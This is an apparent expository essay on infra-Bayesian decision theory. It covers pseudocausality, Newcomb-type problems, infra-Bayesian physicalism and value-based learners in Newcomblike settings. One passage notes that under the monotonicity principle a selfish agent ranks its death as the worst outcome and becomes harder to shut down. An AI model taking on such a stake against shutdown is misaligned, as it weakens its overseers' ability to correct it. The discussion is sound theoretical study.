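Suppose we turn Θ into a D over histories and back again. The value that comes back for a policy π′ is

the minimum over all policies π of Θ(π)(U_H(π′)).

When π is π′, this term is the original value, Θ(π′)(U). In the other terms, the world is arranged for an agent with policy π, but the agent follows π′. Everything happens as it would for π unless the agent does something that π would not have done. That history is then a contradiction, with utility 1. So Θ comes back unchanged only if none of these terms is below the original value:

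Θ(π)(U_H(π′)) ≥ Θ(π′)(U) for all policies π and π′ and every utility function U.

This condition is called *pseudocausality*. We can picture the worst case as chosen by an opponent who can predict the agent wrongly. Under pseudocausality, the opponent gains nothing from a wrong prediction, because the agent's chance of refuting it makes up for any harm it causes.

Every D over histories produces a Θ with this property, even if D fails the equation. The left side of the condition is D applied to a function that equals U on the histories both policies could have produced and 1 everywhere else. That function is at least as high as U_H(π′), so by monotonicity D of that function is at least D(U_H(π′)), which is Θ(π′)(U).

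### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks for money if a fair coin lands heads and rewards only would-be payers if it lands tails. Let the utilities be as follows:

| | Agent would pay | Agent would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Tails | 0.9 | 0.5 |

If D records policies, paying is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and refusing is worth 0.5.

To test whether histories are enough, let D be the credal set generated by two distributions. The first gives probability 1/2 each to "heads, pays" and "tails, rewarded", and the second gives 1/2 each to "heads, refuses" and "tails, not rewarded". The policy of paying could have produced every history except "heads, refuses". After the update on this policy, the first distribution still gives 0.65. The second gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because the agent has an even chance of being asked and proving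 the predictor wrong, so the worst case is 0.65. For the policy of refusing, the first distribution gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the second gives 0.5, so the worst case is 0.5. Both worst-case values are the same as before, so the agent pays.

This agreement depends partly on the utilities. If they were 1 for "heads, pays" and "tails, rewarded" and 0 for "tails, not rewarded", a payer would get 1 when the predictor is right and 0.5 when the predictor takes it for a refuser. Pseudocausality has to hold for every utility function, so counterfactual mugging strictly fails it under the 1-update. But those utilities describe an agent that likes paying. Let *p* be the utility of paying after heads, *r* the utility of a reward and *t* the utility of going unrewarded. A payer loses nothing from a wrong prediction if 0.5 + 0.5*t* ≥ 0.5*p* + 0.5*r*, which simplifies to 1 + *t* ≥ *p* + *r*.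 This is always true when paying is no better than going unrewarded, because *r* is at most 1.

In the version with infinite utility, the problem is pseudocausal without qualification, because any chance of refuting the predictor has infinite value. For credal sets, the condition then amounts to a fairness rule that what happens to an agent must not depend on what it would do in situations of probability zero.

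*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses a weaker condition, which applies to one problem with one set of losses. It requires an optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal if π* could have produced every history that policy leads to. Counterfactual mugging meets this condition because a policy of refusing to pay sometimes leads to a history in which the agent refuses, and the optimal policy never produces such a history.

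XOR blackmail passes too. If the blackmailer wrongly expects an owner who ignores letters to pay, the owner receives a letter whenever there are no termites. The owner ignores it and loses nothing, so the wrong prediction does no harm. With a utility of 1 for no loss and 0 for termite damage, ignoring the letters is worth 0.99 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

### Transparent Newcomb

Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take only that box. The utilities are still 0.8 for taking only the second box when it is full, 0.9 for taking both when the second is full, and 0.1 for taking both when the second is empty.

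Two policies are enough to show the difficulty. The agent takes both boxes under either policy if the second box is empty. If the second box is full, the agent takes only that box under the *one-box policy* and takes both under the *two-box policy*. When D records policies, the one-box policy leads to a full box and is worth 0.8, while the two-box policy leads to an empty box and is worth 0.1.

When D records only histories, it is generated by certainty of "full, takes one" and certainty of "empty, takes both". The two-box policy could not have produced the first history, so updating on that policy gives values of 1 and 0.1. The one-box policy could have produced both histories, so its values are 0.8 and 0.1. The worst case is 0.1 for either policy, so the agent is indifferent between them, even though only the one-box policy would make it rich.

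The opponent can treat a one-boxer as a two-boxer and leave the box empty. The agent then can't refute the prediction, because that would require seeing the box full and taking only that box. In counterfactual mugging, the predictor had to ask for the money half the time, which gave the agent a chance to refute its prediction.

The fixed-point equation does not rule out this failure. D satisfies the equation for histories because each of the two certainties fits a single policy. D also satisfies the natural counterpart of the extra clause, because every policy has a distribution that fits it completely, but it still has the wrong value for one-boxing. In the last section's terms, "if I adopt the one-box policy, the box is full" has a value of 1 when D records policies and 0 when it doesn't.

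The history version can recommend the right policy even when the boxes are transparent, as it does in another case that Gelb works through. There, the predictor leaves the box empty if and only if it foresees that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is to take only that box if it is empty and both if it is full, which earns $1,001,000. An opponent who treats this agent as someone who takes both boxes must show it an empty box, and the agent refutes the prediction by taking only that box.

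However, this problem doesn't satisfy Appel's general condition. Suppose an agent would take both boxes if the second were empty but only the second if it were full. A correct prediction leaves the second box empty. If the predictor mistakes the agent for one that always takes one box, the agent finds the second box full and takes only that box, which is consistent with the prediction. An agent with ordinary preferences benefits from this mistake, so the mistake never determines the worst case. But the mistake would harm an agent that preferred $1,000 to $1 million, and Appel's condition covers that agent too.

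### Predictors that sometimes err

We can always convert a D that records policies into one that doesn't by deleting the policy from each pair. We can also start from Θ and take the minimum over every prediction the opponent might make. By Appel's Theorem 8, both methods give the same first-person description, which is always pseudocausal. But the conversion can change the policies' values. In transparent Newcomb, the one-box policy's value falls from 0.8 to 0.1.

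To find out when the values survive, Appel weakened the condition. For a number *x* above 0 and at most 1, Θ is *x-pseudocausal* if

Θ(π)(U_H(π′)) ≥ Θ(π′)(the lower of U and *x*).

With *x* = 1, *x*-pseudocausality is ordinary pseudocausality. For smaller *x*, a wrong prediction only has to be harmless after we cap utilities at *x* on the right side. Appel proved that if Θ is *x*-pseudocausal and no utility exceeds *x*, deleting the policy changes no values.

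For credal sets, there is an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The condition is that for every μ in Θ(π),

μ(histories that π′ could not have produced) ≥ *x* × (the distance from μ to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′)).

The left side is the agent's chance of refuting the predictor if the predictor expects π and the agent follows π′. The distance on the right measures how much the wrong prediction changes what happens. A predictor may therefore make large changes based on a prediction only if it runs a large risk of being refuted.

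This is easy to derive when each policy has only one distribution. Let ν be the distribution for π′, and let all utilities lie between 0 and *x*. If contradictory histories were worth nothing, replacing ν with μ would lower the expected utility by at most *x* times the distance between ν and μ. But each contradictory history is worth 1, which adds μ's total probability for those histories to the expected utility. The wrong prediction is harmless if this gain is at least as large as the largest possible loss.

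We can apply this to transparent Newcomb with a predictor that errs at a rate of ε, where ε is at most one half. The two policies then have these distributions:

| History | One-box policy | Two-box policy |
|---|---|---|
| Full, takes one | 1 − ε | 0 |
| Full, takes both | 0 | ε |
| Empty, takes both | ε | 1 − ε |

The distributions differ most on "full, takes one", to which one gives 1 − ε and the other gives 0, so the distance between them is 1 − ε. If the opponent treats a one-boxer as a two-boxer, the agent refutes the prediction only when the box is full by mistake, which has probability ε. We therefore need ε ≥ *x*(1 − ε). If the opponent makes the opposite mistake, the chance of refutation is 1 − ε, which is enough for any *x* up to 1. The largest *x* that satisfies both requirements is

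*x* = ε/(1 − ε).

For a perfect predictor this is 0, so no positive *x* works. If the predictor is right only half the time, *x* is 1 and the example is fully pseudocausal.

With the original utilities, the one-box policy is worth 0.8 − 0.7ε if the opponent predicts it correctly and 0.1 + 0.9ε otherwise. When D records only histories, the one-box policy's value is the lower of the two. The two-box policy is worth 0.1 + 0.8ε in either format.

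| Error rate | *x* | One-box policy, policies recorded | One-box policy, histories only | Two-box policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.793 | 0.109 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 45% | 0.818 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.46 |

Any error is enough to rank the two policies correctly, but the margin is tiny and exists only because a contradiction is worth 1 and taking both boxes with the second one full is worth 0.9. In Gelb's noisy version, that outcome already has the best possible score, so the two policies tie if the agent plays once.

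Ranking these two policies correctly also doesn't help much if the agent has other options. Suppose it can walk away before seeing the boxes, for a utility of 0.2. With a 1% error rate, an agent that uses only histories values staying at 0.109 and walks away, although one-boxing would earn it 0.793 on average. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, since an agent that the driver wrongly distrusts usually dies in the desert before it can show that it would have paid. With the earlier utilities and a driver who is right 99% of the time, the value of paying falls from 0.396 to 0.01, just above the 0.005 for refusing.

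Dividing all the utilities by 100, including the 0.2 for walking away, solves this problem. A one-boxer whom the opponent takes for a two-boxer then gets 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. That is more than the 0.00793 it gets from a correct prediction, so 0.00793 is the worst case and the agent stays. But the agent's decision then depends on the scale of its utilities, even though D satisfies the equation. The scale independence we derived from Proposition 3 holds only when D records policies. Appel describes the choice of scale as a trade-off, in which giving contradictions more weight lets more problems fit the history format but makes diagonalisation more tempting.

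Repeating the problem helps without any change of scale. Suppose the agent plays 300 rounds with an error rate of 1%, its utility is the average over the rounds, and a single refutation makes the whole history a contradiction. If the opponent treats a one-boxer as a two-boxer every time, it has only a 5% chance of never being refuted. The agent's expected utility is then about 0.96, compared with 0.793 from correct predictions. The opponent could risk wrong predictions in just a few rounds, but these would have little effect on a long average. Gelb shows that for the noisy problem, one-boxing on a full box is optimal once there are enough rounds, and that its average loss approaches the loss under correct predictions. She also states a theorem that this convergence occurs for every problem that meets her condition.

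With infinite utility, repetition is unnecessary, because even an error rate of one in a billion gives a wrongly predicted one-boxer infinite value. The opponent must then predict correctly, and one-boxing keeps its full value of nearly 0.8. If the error rate is zero, the value drops to 0.1. In 2020 Kosoy and Appel removed this drop by adding a label to each measure that marks some contradictions as possible even if they have probability zero. These contradictions have infinite value, so the opponent has to avoid them. This handles perfect predictors but requires a more complicated kind of measure, and acausal descriptions already handle them by recording the policy.

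### Replacing contradictions with a state

The history format also has a step-by-step version, which works like the earlier one except that the stored histories don't include a policy. An action that departs from the stored history still leads to ⊥, so the agent affects the world by making bad histories inconsistent. When the stored histories included policies, the agent also had to update the starting state on its own policy, but here it affects the world only through its actions.

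According to Appel's Theorem 4, this limitation applies to step-by-step descriptions in general. Whatever its states contain, such a description leads to a pseudocausal Θ if the agent only supplies actions and the steps are regular, though Θ may still need normalising. Regular steps never magnify the difference between two utility functions, never lower the value of a constant, and have values that cannot suddenly jump up in the limit. In non-compact spaces, they must also meet one more technical requirement.

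To get the acausal answer, the agent therefore has to update on its policy as well as record it in the states. In Gelb's step-by-step models, each state consists of a policy and the observations so far, and an action that departs from the stored policy leads to a contradiction. But the agent never updates the starting state on its own policy, so the opponent can store a different one. In transparent Newcomb, an agent with such a model learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy is.

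The contradictions themselves are easy to replace. We can make Nirvana, the imaginary observation from Kosoy and Appel's 2020 work, a state the agent never leaves, and give every history that reaches it a utility of 1. An action that contradicts the stored history then leads to Nirvana instead of ⊥. Appel's formal version also allows Nirvana after a matching action, but this changes nothing because an outcome with utility 1 never lowers the worst case.

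By Theorem 7, the new description is causal and gives every policy the same value as before. The main part of the proof uses Theorem 6, by which any regular step-by-step description leads to a causal Θ if it starts from an infradistribution and every step returns a credal set. A step that returns ⊥ doesn't qualify, but a step that returns certainty of Nirvana does, because that is an ordinary probability distribution.

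Gelb avoids the extra state by using losses and letting probabilities add up to less than 1. The missing probability is the probability of a contradiction. It contributes no loss, which has the same effect as giving the contradiction a utility of 1.

Nirvana is less effective if it gives a reward of 1 on each day after the agent reaches it, instead of making the whole history worth 1. If the agent gives each day 99% of the weight of the day before, a refutation on day 300 affects only about 5% of its total utility. An opponent could therefore harm the agent today on the basis of a false prediction about the distant future, and the eventual refutation would hardly make up for the harm. Appel left it to later work to find out how well the daily version does as agents become more patient.

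### Running a policy in an environment

In the third format, D covers *deterministic environments*. A deterministic environment *e* is a rule that gives the next observation after every possible sequence of actions and observations that ends in an action. It is the counterpart of a policy, which gives the next action. A policy π and an environment *e* together determine exactly one history, which we can write π·*e*. If E is an infradistribution over environments, the first-person description is

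Θ(π)(U) = E(the function that takes *e* to U(π·*e*)).

Here the agent finds out what would follow from π by running π in each environment, without updating on anything. Every environment has a response to every action, so contradictions don't arise and a policy gets no bonus for being unlikely.

This is also why every causal description is pseudocausal. Suppose the opponent expects π, but the agent follows π′. If π′ could have produced the history π·*e*, then running π′ in *e* produces the same history, so the agent gets the same utility as if the opponent had expected π′. Otherwise, the utility is 1. Either way, the agent does at least as well as it would have if the opponent's expectation had been correct.

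The evidential description of the original Newcomb's problem counts as causal in the narrow sense used here, even though the action doesn't physically put the money in the box. The agent sees what it has won only after it acts, so the description fits a single deterministic environment in which taking one box yields $1 million and taking both yields $1,000. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit this format unless we add Nirvana. After tails, the agent has done nothing to reveal whether it would have paid after heads, so an environment has to give payers and refusers the same reward.

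To get E from Θ, we take all the distributions over environments that, for every policy π, lead to a member of Θ(π) when the agent runs π. This is the construction for credal sets, and the general one uses the corresponding operations on infradistributions. Θ is causal if running the policies in E returns Θ. By Theorem 5, the match is exact in both directions when turning E into Θ and back also returns E.

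Unlike the earlier equations, this one only selects a standard representative from among descriptions that an agent can't tell apart. Every E leads to a causal Θ. If E doesn't satisfy the equation, the round trip replaces it with the largest infradistribution that leads to the same Θ, and no policy's value changes. By contrast, a D over policies and histories that fails its equation can give policies the wrong values, as the 50–50 forecast of Newcomb's problem did.

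Morgenbesser's coin shows what the standard representative leaves out. Each deterministic environment specifies how the coin lands if you bet and how it lands if you decline, so a distribution over environments can relate the two outcomes. The probability that the coin lands the same way under both choices is 1 if the machine makes the same toss whatever you do, and one half if it makes a separate toss when you bet. This difference disappears when each world contains only one policy.

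But both machines give even odds for each choice, so they lead to the same Θ, and the round trip turns both into the same E. This E contains every distribution over environments in which the coin is fair under each choice. The probability that the coin lands the same way whether or not you bet can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. If you decline and see heads, E no longer determines whether you would have won.

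## Finding the agent's policy in a description of the physical world

All the formats so far describe worlds in terms of an agent's policy, actions and observations, but physics describes them in terms of particles or fields, with nothing labelled as a policy. Before an agent can apply the fixed-point equation to a physical description, someone has to supply a rule for identifying the policy and the history from each physical state. Reinforcement learning usually skips this step because, as Kosoy told AXRP, it treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel and leaves out the physical world.

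### Reading a policy off a state

With such a rule, the translations work much as before. To find out what follows from π, the agent 1-updates D on the worlds for which the rule returns π, then reads off the history. Actions and observations may be fairly easy to identify, because they correspond to events at the agent's motors and sensors. The policy is harder to identify, because it includes responses to observations the agent may never make. If it is sunny every day, the umbrella-carrying agent's actions don't show what it would have done after rain, so the rule has to derive this from the agent's mechanism. This already involves a counterfactual, although it is about how a machine would respond to an input, not about the consequences of a choice.

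Appel's theorem avoids the problem of finding the agent's policy in a physical description because every state in it comes with a policy. He acknowledged this limit and left open which physical descriptions, and which rules for reading them, yield a usable first-person description. He also left open what happens when the agent can die or its boundary with the world breaks down in some other way. Ideally, he wanted a model in which the agent might not exist.

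If an agent dies on the third day, it takes no action on the fourth, so there is no action that day to apply the rule to. An agent that forgets yesterday's rain may act as if yesterday had been sunny, and then its action doesn't match what its policy prescribes for the true history. If nobody ever builds the agent, there is no mechanism to examine.

An agent's choice can be reversed when some possible worlds don't contain the agent. Suppose a builder predicts with 90% reliability whether a robot of a given design would be helpful, and builds it only if the prediction is that it would. The utility is 0.6 with a helpful robot, 0.7 with an unhelpful one and 0 with none. The helpful policy then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and the unhelpful one 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. But if the rule returns no policy for a world without the robot, the 1-update on either policy excludes that world and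 gives it a utility of 1. This raises the helpful policy's value to 0.64 and the unhelpful one's to 0.97. A robot that reasons this way chooses to be unhelpful, because unhelpful designs are rarely built and the world without the robot now has a utility of 1.

The fixed-point equation detects this mistake. The argument for Proposition 3 shows that a credal set satisfies the equation only if each distribution that generates it assigns probability 1 to the agent existing and having a particular policy. But the equation doesn't correct the mistake, because a round trip leaves the policies' values unchanged.

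### Beliefs about physics and programs

A robot's program has definite outputs even if nobody builds the robot, just as 7 × 9 is 63 even if nobody works it out. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Appel published in November 2021, uses this fact to find the agent's policy in a description of the physical world.

The alternative was to attach a reading rule, or *bridge rule*, to every hypothesis about the world. Kosoy and Appel object that the bridge rule is probably more complicated than the laws of physics, which is a problem for an agent that prefers simple hypotheses. Bridge rules also make some strange hypotheses look simple. In an example Kosoy gave on AXRP, someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. "When all the pixels go black, the laws of physics change" is a short addition to a theory about pixels, so the agent has to take it seriously. In a theory about particles, the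 same addition is extremely long because it has to specify which particles make up the camera.

A physicalist hypothesis, J, is a joint belief about the physical state of the world, *x*, and an *assignment*, *y*, which lists an output for every program under consideration. Most assignments get some outputs wrong, but an agent that hasn't run the programs can't tell which assignments these are.

Formally, J is a closed convex set of weightings over pairs (*y*, *x*). The weights in each may add up to less than 1, and lowering some of them gives another member of J. As in Gelb's models with losses, missing weight has the same effect as a utility of 1.

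### The bridge transform

J doesn't directly specify which programs the world runs. The *bridge transform* determines this by adding to each pair (*y*, *x*) a set S of the assignments that the physical facts leave open. If every assignment in S gives a program the same output, the physical facts determine that output, and the program counts as running in the theory. If the outputs differ, nothing in the world depends on which one is right, so the program is not running, or not completely.

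This notion of running is broad. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a revision of the theory, points out that the world computes 7 × 9 whenever 63 items are arranged in a 7-by-9 grid.

A weighting over triples (*y*, S, *x*) belongs to the bridge transform of J if it meets two conditions:

- Every triple with positive weight has *y* in S.
- Take any rule that replaces assignments with assignments. Apply it to *y* in every triple, delete the triples in which the new assignment is not in S, and then drop S. The result must belong to J.

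So if S leaves a different output open, J must allow the same physical state to occur with that output.

Suppose a computer simulates a person's afternoon, outputs 1 if the person laughs and 0 otherwise, and then controls a lamp. Let this digit stand for the simulation's whole output. Because the wiring is poor, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The agent has no idea what the output is, so J allows both outputs and every mixture of them.

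In the triples where S contains both outputs, the simulation isn't running. If we replace every output with 0, J limits their weight to at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.8 with it off. If we replace every output with 1, the limits are 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs of limits apply, so the weight is at most 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off. The probability that the simulation doesn't run is therefore at most 0.3.

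Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs, this limit is always 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. Here the distance is 0.7. The simulation would certainly run if the lamp followed the output perfectly, but it might not run at all if the lamp ignored the output.

Whether a program runs seems to depend on what the agent knows. If J allowed only the output 1, S could never contain 0, and the simulation would count as running however the lamp behaved. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it has learned a fact, the world contains a record of it. This reply is less convincing when the agent assumes something false, because its memory can record a false assumption just as well.

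### Evaluating a policy

The programs that *y* covers include the agent's own program, G. Let G(*h*) be the action that G outputs after the history *h*. Since *y* lists an output for every G(*h*), it contains a complete policy. The agent therefore doesn't need to find its policy in the physical state, but it does need to know its own program.

To evaluate π, the agent applies the bridge transform, keeps the resulting weightings under which G's outputs fit π, and takes the worst case. Because lowering the weights in a weighting never removes it from the transform's set, this is the same as restricting every weighting to the triples that fit π and counting the lost weight as utility 1. So the 1-update still serves as the counterfactual, but the agent now updates on the event "my program outputs π".

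Utility depends on *y* and S but not on *x*, because different hypotheses may describe physical states in different terms. If utility depended on *x*, an agent that wants diamonds would need one rule for finding them in a hypothesis about atoms and another for a hypothesis about quantum fields. Kosoy and Appel instead define utility by which computations the world runs, so the agent checks whether the world runs the computations that would simulate a history containing diamonds. They leave open how to do this when the theory of physics that defines diamonds is random.

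Now the agent decides whether to switch on the computer with the lamp. The physical state records the agent's choice and the state of the lamp, which stays dark if the computer is off. The utility is 1 if the simulation runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent switches the computer on, the simulation fails to run with probability at most 0.3, so the worst-case expected utility is 0.7. If the agent leaves it off, the physical state is the same whatever the simulation would output. In the worst case the simulation doesn't run, and the utility is 0.

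The builder's robot also gets the right answer if its utilities depend only on computations. The assignment contains the design's policy even in the world where nobody builds the robot, so that world keeps its real utility of 0. The helpful policy therefore scores higher, 0.54 to 0.07. If nothing in a world depends on G, every policy has the same value there, so the agent can ignore that world when choosing.

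Someone could run G on an invented history. If G had to match π after every history, the agent would be responsible for actions based on events that never happened. Kosoy and Appel want an agent to be able to trust its memory, so their preferred definition requires G(*h*) to match π only if the world ran G at every earlier point in *h*, G output the recorded actions, and the history is consistent with the agent's computer working correctly. They call this definition tentative.

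### What remains of the fixed-point condition

Combining a first-person description Θ with total uncertainty over policies gives a physicalist hypothesis, J = ⊤ ⋉ Θ, in the same way that it gives a D. Kosoy and Appel prove that if Θ is causal and agrees with how the agent's computer works, evaluating policies through the bridge transform returns the same values as evaluating them with Θ. So one direction of the round trip in Theorem 2 still holds for causal descriptions. But a physicalist hypothesis doesn't have to come from such a Θ, and no equation requires it to leave the agent's policy open.

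The theory fails if J consists of a single probability distribution and everything below it. Nearly all programs then count as running, and most policies get the maximum utility because J excludes them. Kosoy and Appel conclude that counterfactuals make sense only if the agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour is not an ordinary probability.

The theory's fixed-point result concerns which programs run. If we treat S as the physical state and apply the 2021 bridge transform again, the result adds only the possibility that more programs are running. With the revised transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, the second application changes nothing. A belief about *y* and S comes back unchanged exactly when *y* is always in S and the belief treats every assignment in S as possibly correct.

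This condition rules out beliefs that predict the output of a program that isn't running, but it allows certainty about the output of a running program. An agent's program is running while the agent deliberates, so the agent can still be certain of its own output. For example, the belief that G is running and outputs "take one box" meets the condition. An agent with this belief takes both boxes, because the policies the belief excludes still get the maximum value. To prevent this, J needs a counterpart of the extra clause, under which every policy has a weighting that gives it the full weight of 1.

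### The monotonicity objection

The bridge transform can put an upper bound on the probability that a program doesn't run, but never on the probability that it does. It always allows S to contain only *y*, in which case every program runs. Kosoy and Appel allow this because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal computations that a coarser one missed.

Suppose the simulated afternoon would be miserable, so the utility is 0 if the simulation runs and 1 if it doesn't. The agent should leave the computer off. But in the worst case the simulation runs anyway, somewhere J doesn't describe in detail, so both choices are worth 0. In general, only utility functions that never fall when the world runs more programs can fully guide the agent's choices. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*.

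It has strange consequences. An agent that might experience a red room, a green room, both or neither has to rank "neither" lowest and "both" highest, even if the green room is a torture chamber. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome, and creating another copy of the agent never makes things worse. As Kosoy and Appel note, this makes a selfish agent harder to shut down.

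Kosoy and Appel's proposed utility function for selfish agents takes the value for the agent's best-off copy, which can change the answer in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that after heads, paying is worth 0.4 and refusing 0.5, and that after tails, the agent gets 0.55 with the reward and 0.2 without it. Paying is then worth 0.475 on average and refusing 0.35, so the agent should pay. But after tails, the predictor simulates the agent seeing heads, and the simulation counts as a copy. If the agent refuses, its simulated copy keeps the money and gets 0.5, which replaces the real agent's 0.2. This raises the average for refusing to 0.5, so the agent refuses. They recognise that the translation fails for pseudocausal problems and expect a utility function that ignores such simulations to avoid the failure.

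They consider four responses to the monotonicity objection. The one they find most plausible is that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution gave them no reason to be. The second is that the formalism is wrong. The third is that an agent can never be certain what follows death, so it could rank death above the worst outcome by giving some probability to an afterlife. This seems to misdescribe the preference, because someone who would rather die than be tortured needn't have any view about an afterlife. The fourth is to accept the monotonicity principle. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the framework.

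The 2025 revision drops the principle. Its *conservative* bridge transform starts from the weightings in which as few programs run as the physical facts allow, and adds only what the fixed-point result requires. The table gives the values of switching the computer on and leaving it off under each transform.

| What the agent wants | Original, on | Original, off | Conservative, on | Conservative, off |
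|---|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation to run | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The simulation not to run | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

A drawback of the conservative transform is that narrowing J can introduce a new possibility about which programs run, which never happens under the original transform. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives an example with two possible assignments and a single physical state. If the agent doesn't know which assignment is right, the transform implies that nothing is running. Once the agent rules one out, the transform implies that everything is running, a possibility it had previously excluded. An agent that wants to keep a simulation from running therefore has a reason not to work out the simulation's output.

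Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. It is unclear whether it does, because there is still no theory of learning for physicalist agents. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the original version of the framework to quantum theory and calls the framework "somewhat tentative". Several of the paper's proofs rely on monotonicity.

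### Cartesian frames

Cartesian frames, which Garrabrant introduced in 2020, are another way to divide a world into an agent and an environment. A frame over a set of possible worlds consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a function that maps each pair of option and environment to the resulting world. For example, the options can be policies and the worlds histories, with the function running a policy π in a deterministic environment *e* to get the history π·*e*. The same set of worlds can have many frames, with the boundary between agent and environment in different places.

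In Newcomb's problem, the counterfactuals depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose the only possible worlds are "one box, full" and "both boxes, empty". A frame with two options and a single environment can assign one of these worlds to each option, which gives the evidential description. If we instead treat the content of the opaque box as part of the environment, we need one environment in which the box is full and another in which it is empty. Taking both boxes when the opaque box is full would then lead to a world in which the predictor erred, which isn't one of the possible worlds. A causal decision theorist therefore has to add worlds before drawing the boundary there. The definition of a frame allows both boundaries and gives no reason to prefer one.

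## How an agent could learn the right counterfactuals

False answers can satisfy the fixed-point equation as easily as true ones, so an agent has to get the true ones from its designer or from experience. But experience only provides data about the policy the agent actually follows. An agent that takes both boxes every day never observes what one-boxing leads to. A complete policy covers the agent's whole life, so no agent can try more than one. It can only test policies for shorter episodes, and only if the same problem comes up repeatedly and it behaves differently on different occasions.

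Even then, the agent may be testing the wrong thing. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues describe a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the careful days probably look better because they have fewer accidents. But if the manufacturer sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, people learn that these cars give way and start cutting them off. The experiment didn't measure how other drivers behave when they know a car is careful.

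The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent faces the boxes daily and tosses a biased coin, so that it one-boxes with probability *p*. The predictor knows *p* but can't foresee the toss, so it fills the opaque box with probability *p*. With the earlier utilities, one-boxing then yields 0.8*p* on average and two-boxing yields 0.8*p* + 0.1. If *p* is one half, these are 0.4 and 0.5, exactly the values in the causal description of the problem. However long the agent keeps records, two-boxing will look better by 0.1. Yet its average over all days is

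*p* × 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*)(0.8*p* + 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*,

which is highest if it always takes one box.

If the predictor could foresee each toss, the agent's records would instead show 0.8 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, as in the evidential description. So such experiments can support either description, depending on what the predictor can see.

### Learners that assign values to actions

In 2021, Bell and colleagues asked what standard reinforcement learning does in such situations. In an ordinary decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the reward and the next state. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which here means the probabilities with which it picks its actions in each state.

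The learners they studied are *value-based*. Such a learner estimates the future reward from each action in each state, updates these estimates from experience, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. It also explores, but less and less over time.

Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns *ratifiable* policies. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. They proved that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to pick the action with the highest estimated value almost always. If some other action did better under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect this, and the learner would switch.

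In Newcomb's problem with an unforeseeable coin toss, two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. Suppose a learner starts by one-boxing 99% of the time. One-boxing yields 0.792, but its occasional two-boxing yields 0.892, so it switches. Once it two-boxes 99% of the time, one-boxing yields 0.008 and two-boxing 0.108. The learner has no reason to switch back, although its average has fallen from 0.793 to 0.107.

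Each of the agent's estimates is a correct answer to the question of what an action would yield if its policy, and therefore the prediction, stayed the same. Causal decision theorists think this is the right question. But an agent deciding which policy to adopt needs to know what happens when the policy changes, and it can't learn that from more accurate estimates of this kind.

Exploration makes matters worse here, although it is the usual remedy for agents with false beliefs about actions they never take. Bell and colleagues also proved a weaker theorem for learners that may stop exploring. It requires only that all the actions the learner still takes have equal value, which is true of any policy that always takes the same action. A learner could therefore one-box forever if it stopped trying two-boxing early enough, but this would be a matter of luck, since it could just as well get stuck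 on two-boxing.

Some learners never converge to a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. Choosing each city with equal probability is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a learner that always gives nearly all the probability to the action it rates highest can't converge to an even mix, so it can't converge to any policy. Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which learners that shift their probabilities more gradually almost surely fail to converge.

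Despite these results, value-based learning can still work around predictors. In a version of Death in Damascus where one city is safer, the only ratifiable policy is again the best one, and in simulations the gradual learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what the car does and not to its reputation. If a predictor foresees individual actions with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary decision process, in which a value-based learner can learn that one-boxing earns more.

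### Learners that assign values to policies

The agent with the coin could avoid the trap by recording its average reward for each value of *p* rather than for each action. If it spent a month at *p* = 0.2 and a month at *p* = 0.8, it would find averages of about 0.24 and 0.66. Bell and colleagues note that, in earlier work, learners that assign values directly to policies usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider.

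This is feasible when the agent has only one number to vary, but the umbrella-carrying agent has 2^1023 policies for ten days. It can try only a tiny fraction of them, so it needs an assumption that connects the policies it has tried with the others. In the coin example, the assumption might be that the average reward is a straight-line function of *p*. The two months of data then imply a value of 0.8 for always one-boxing, which the agent has never done. But those data don't rule out a predictor that treats perfectly consistent agents differently. The agent's beliefs about untried policies depend partly on the data and partly on the assumption, which it can check only by trying more policies.

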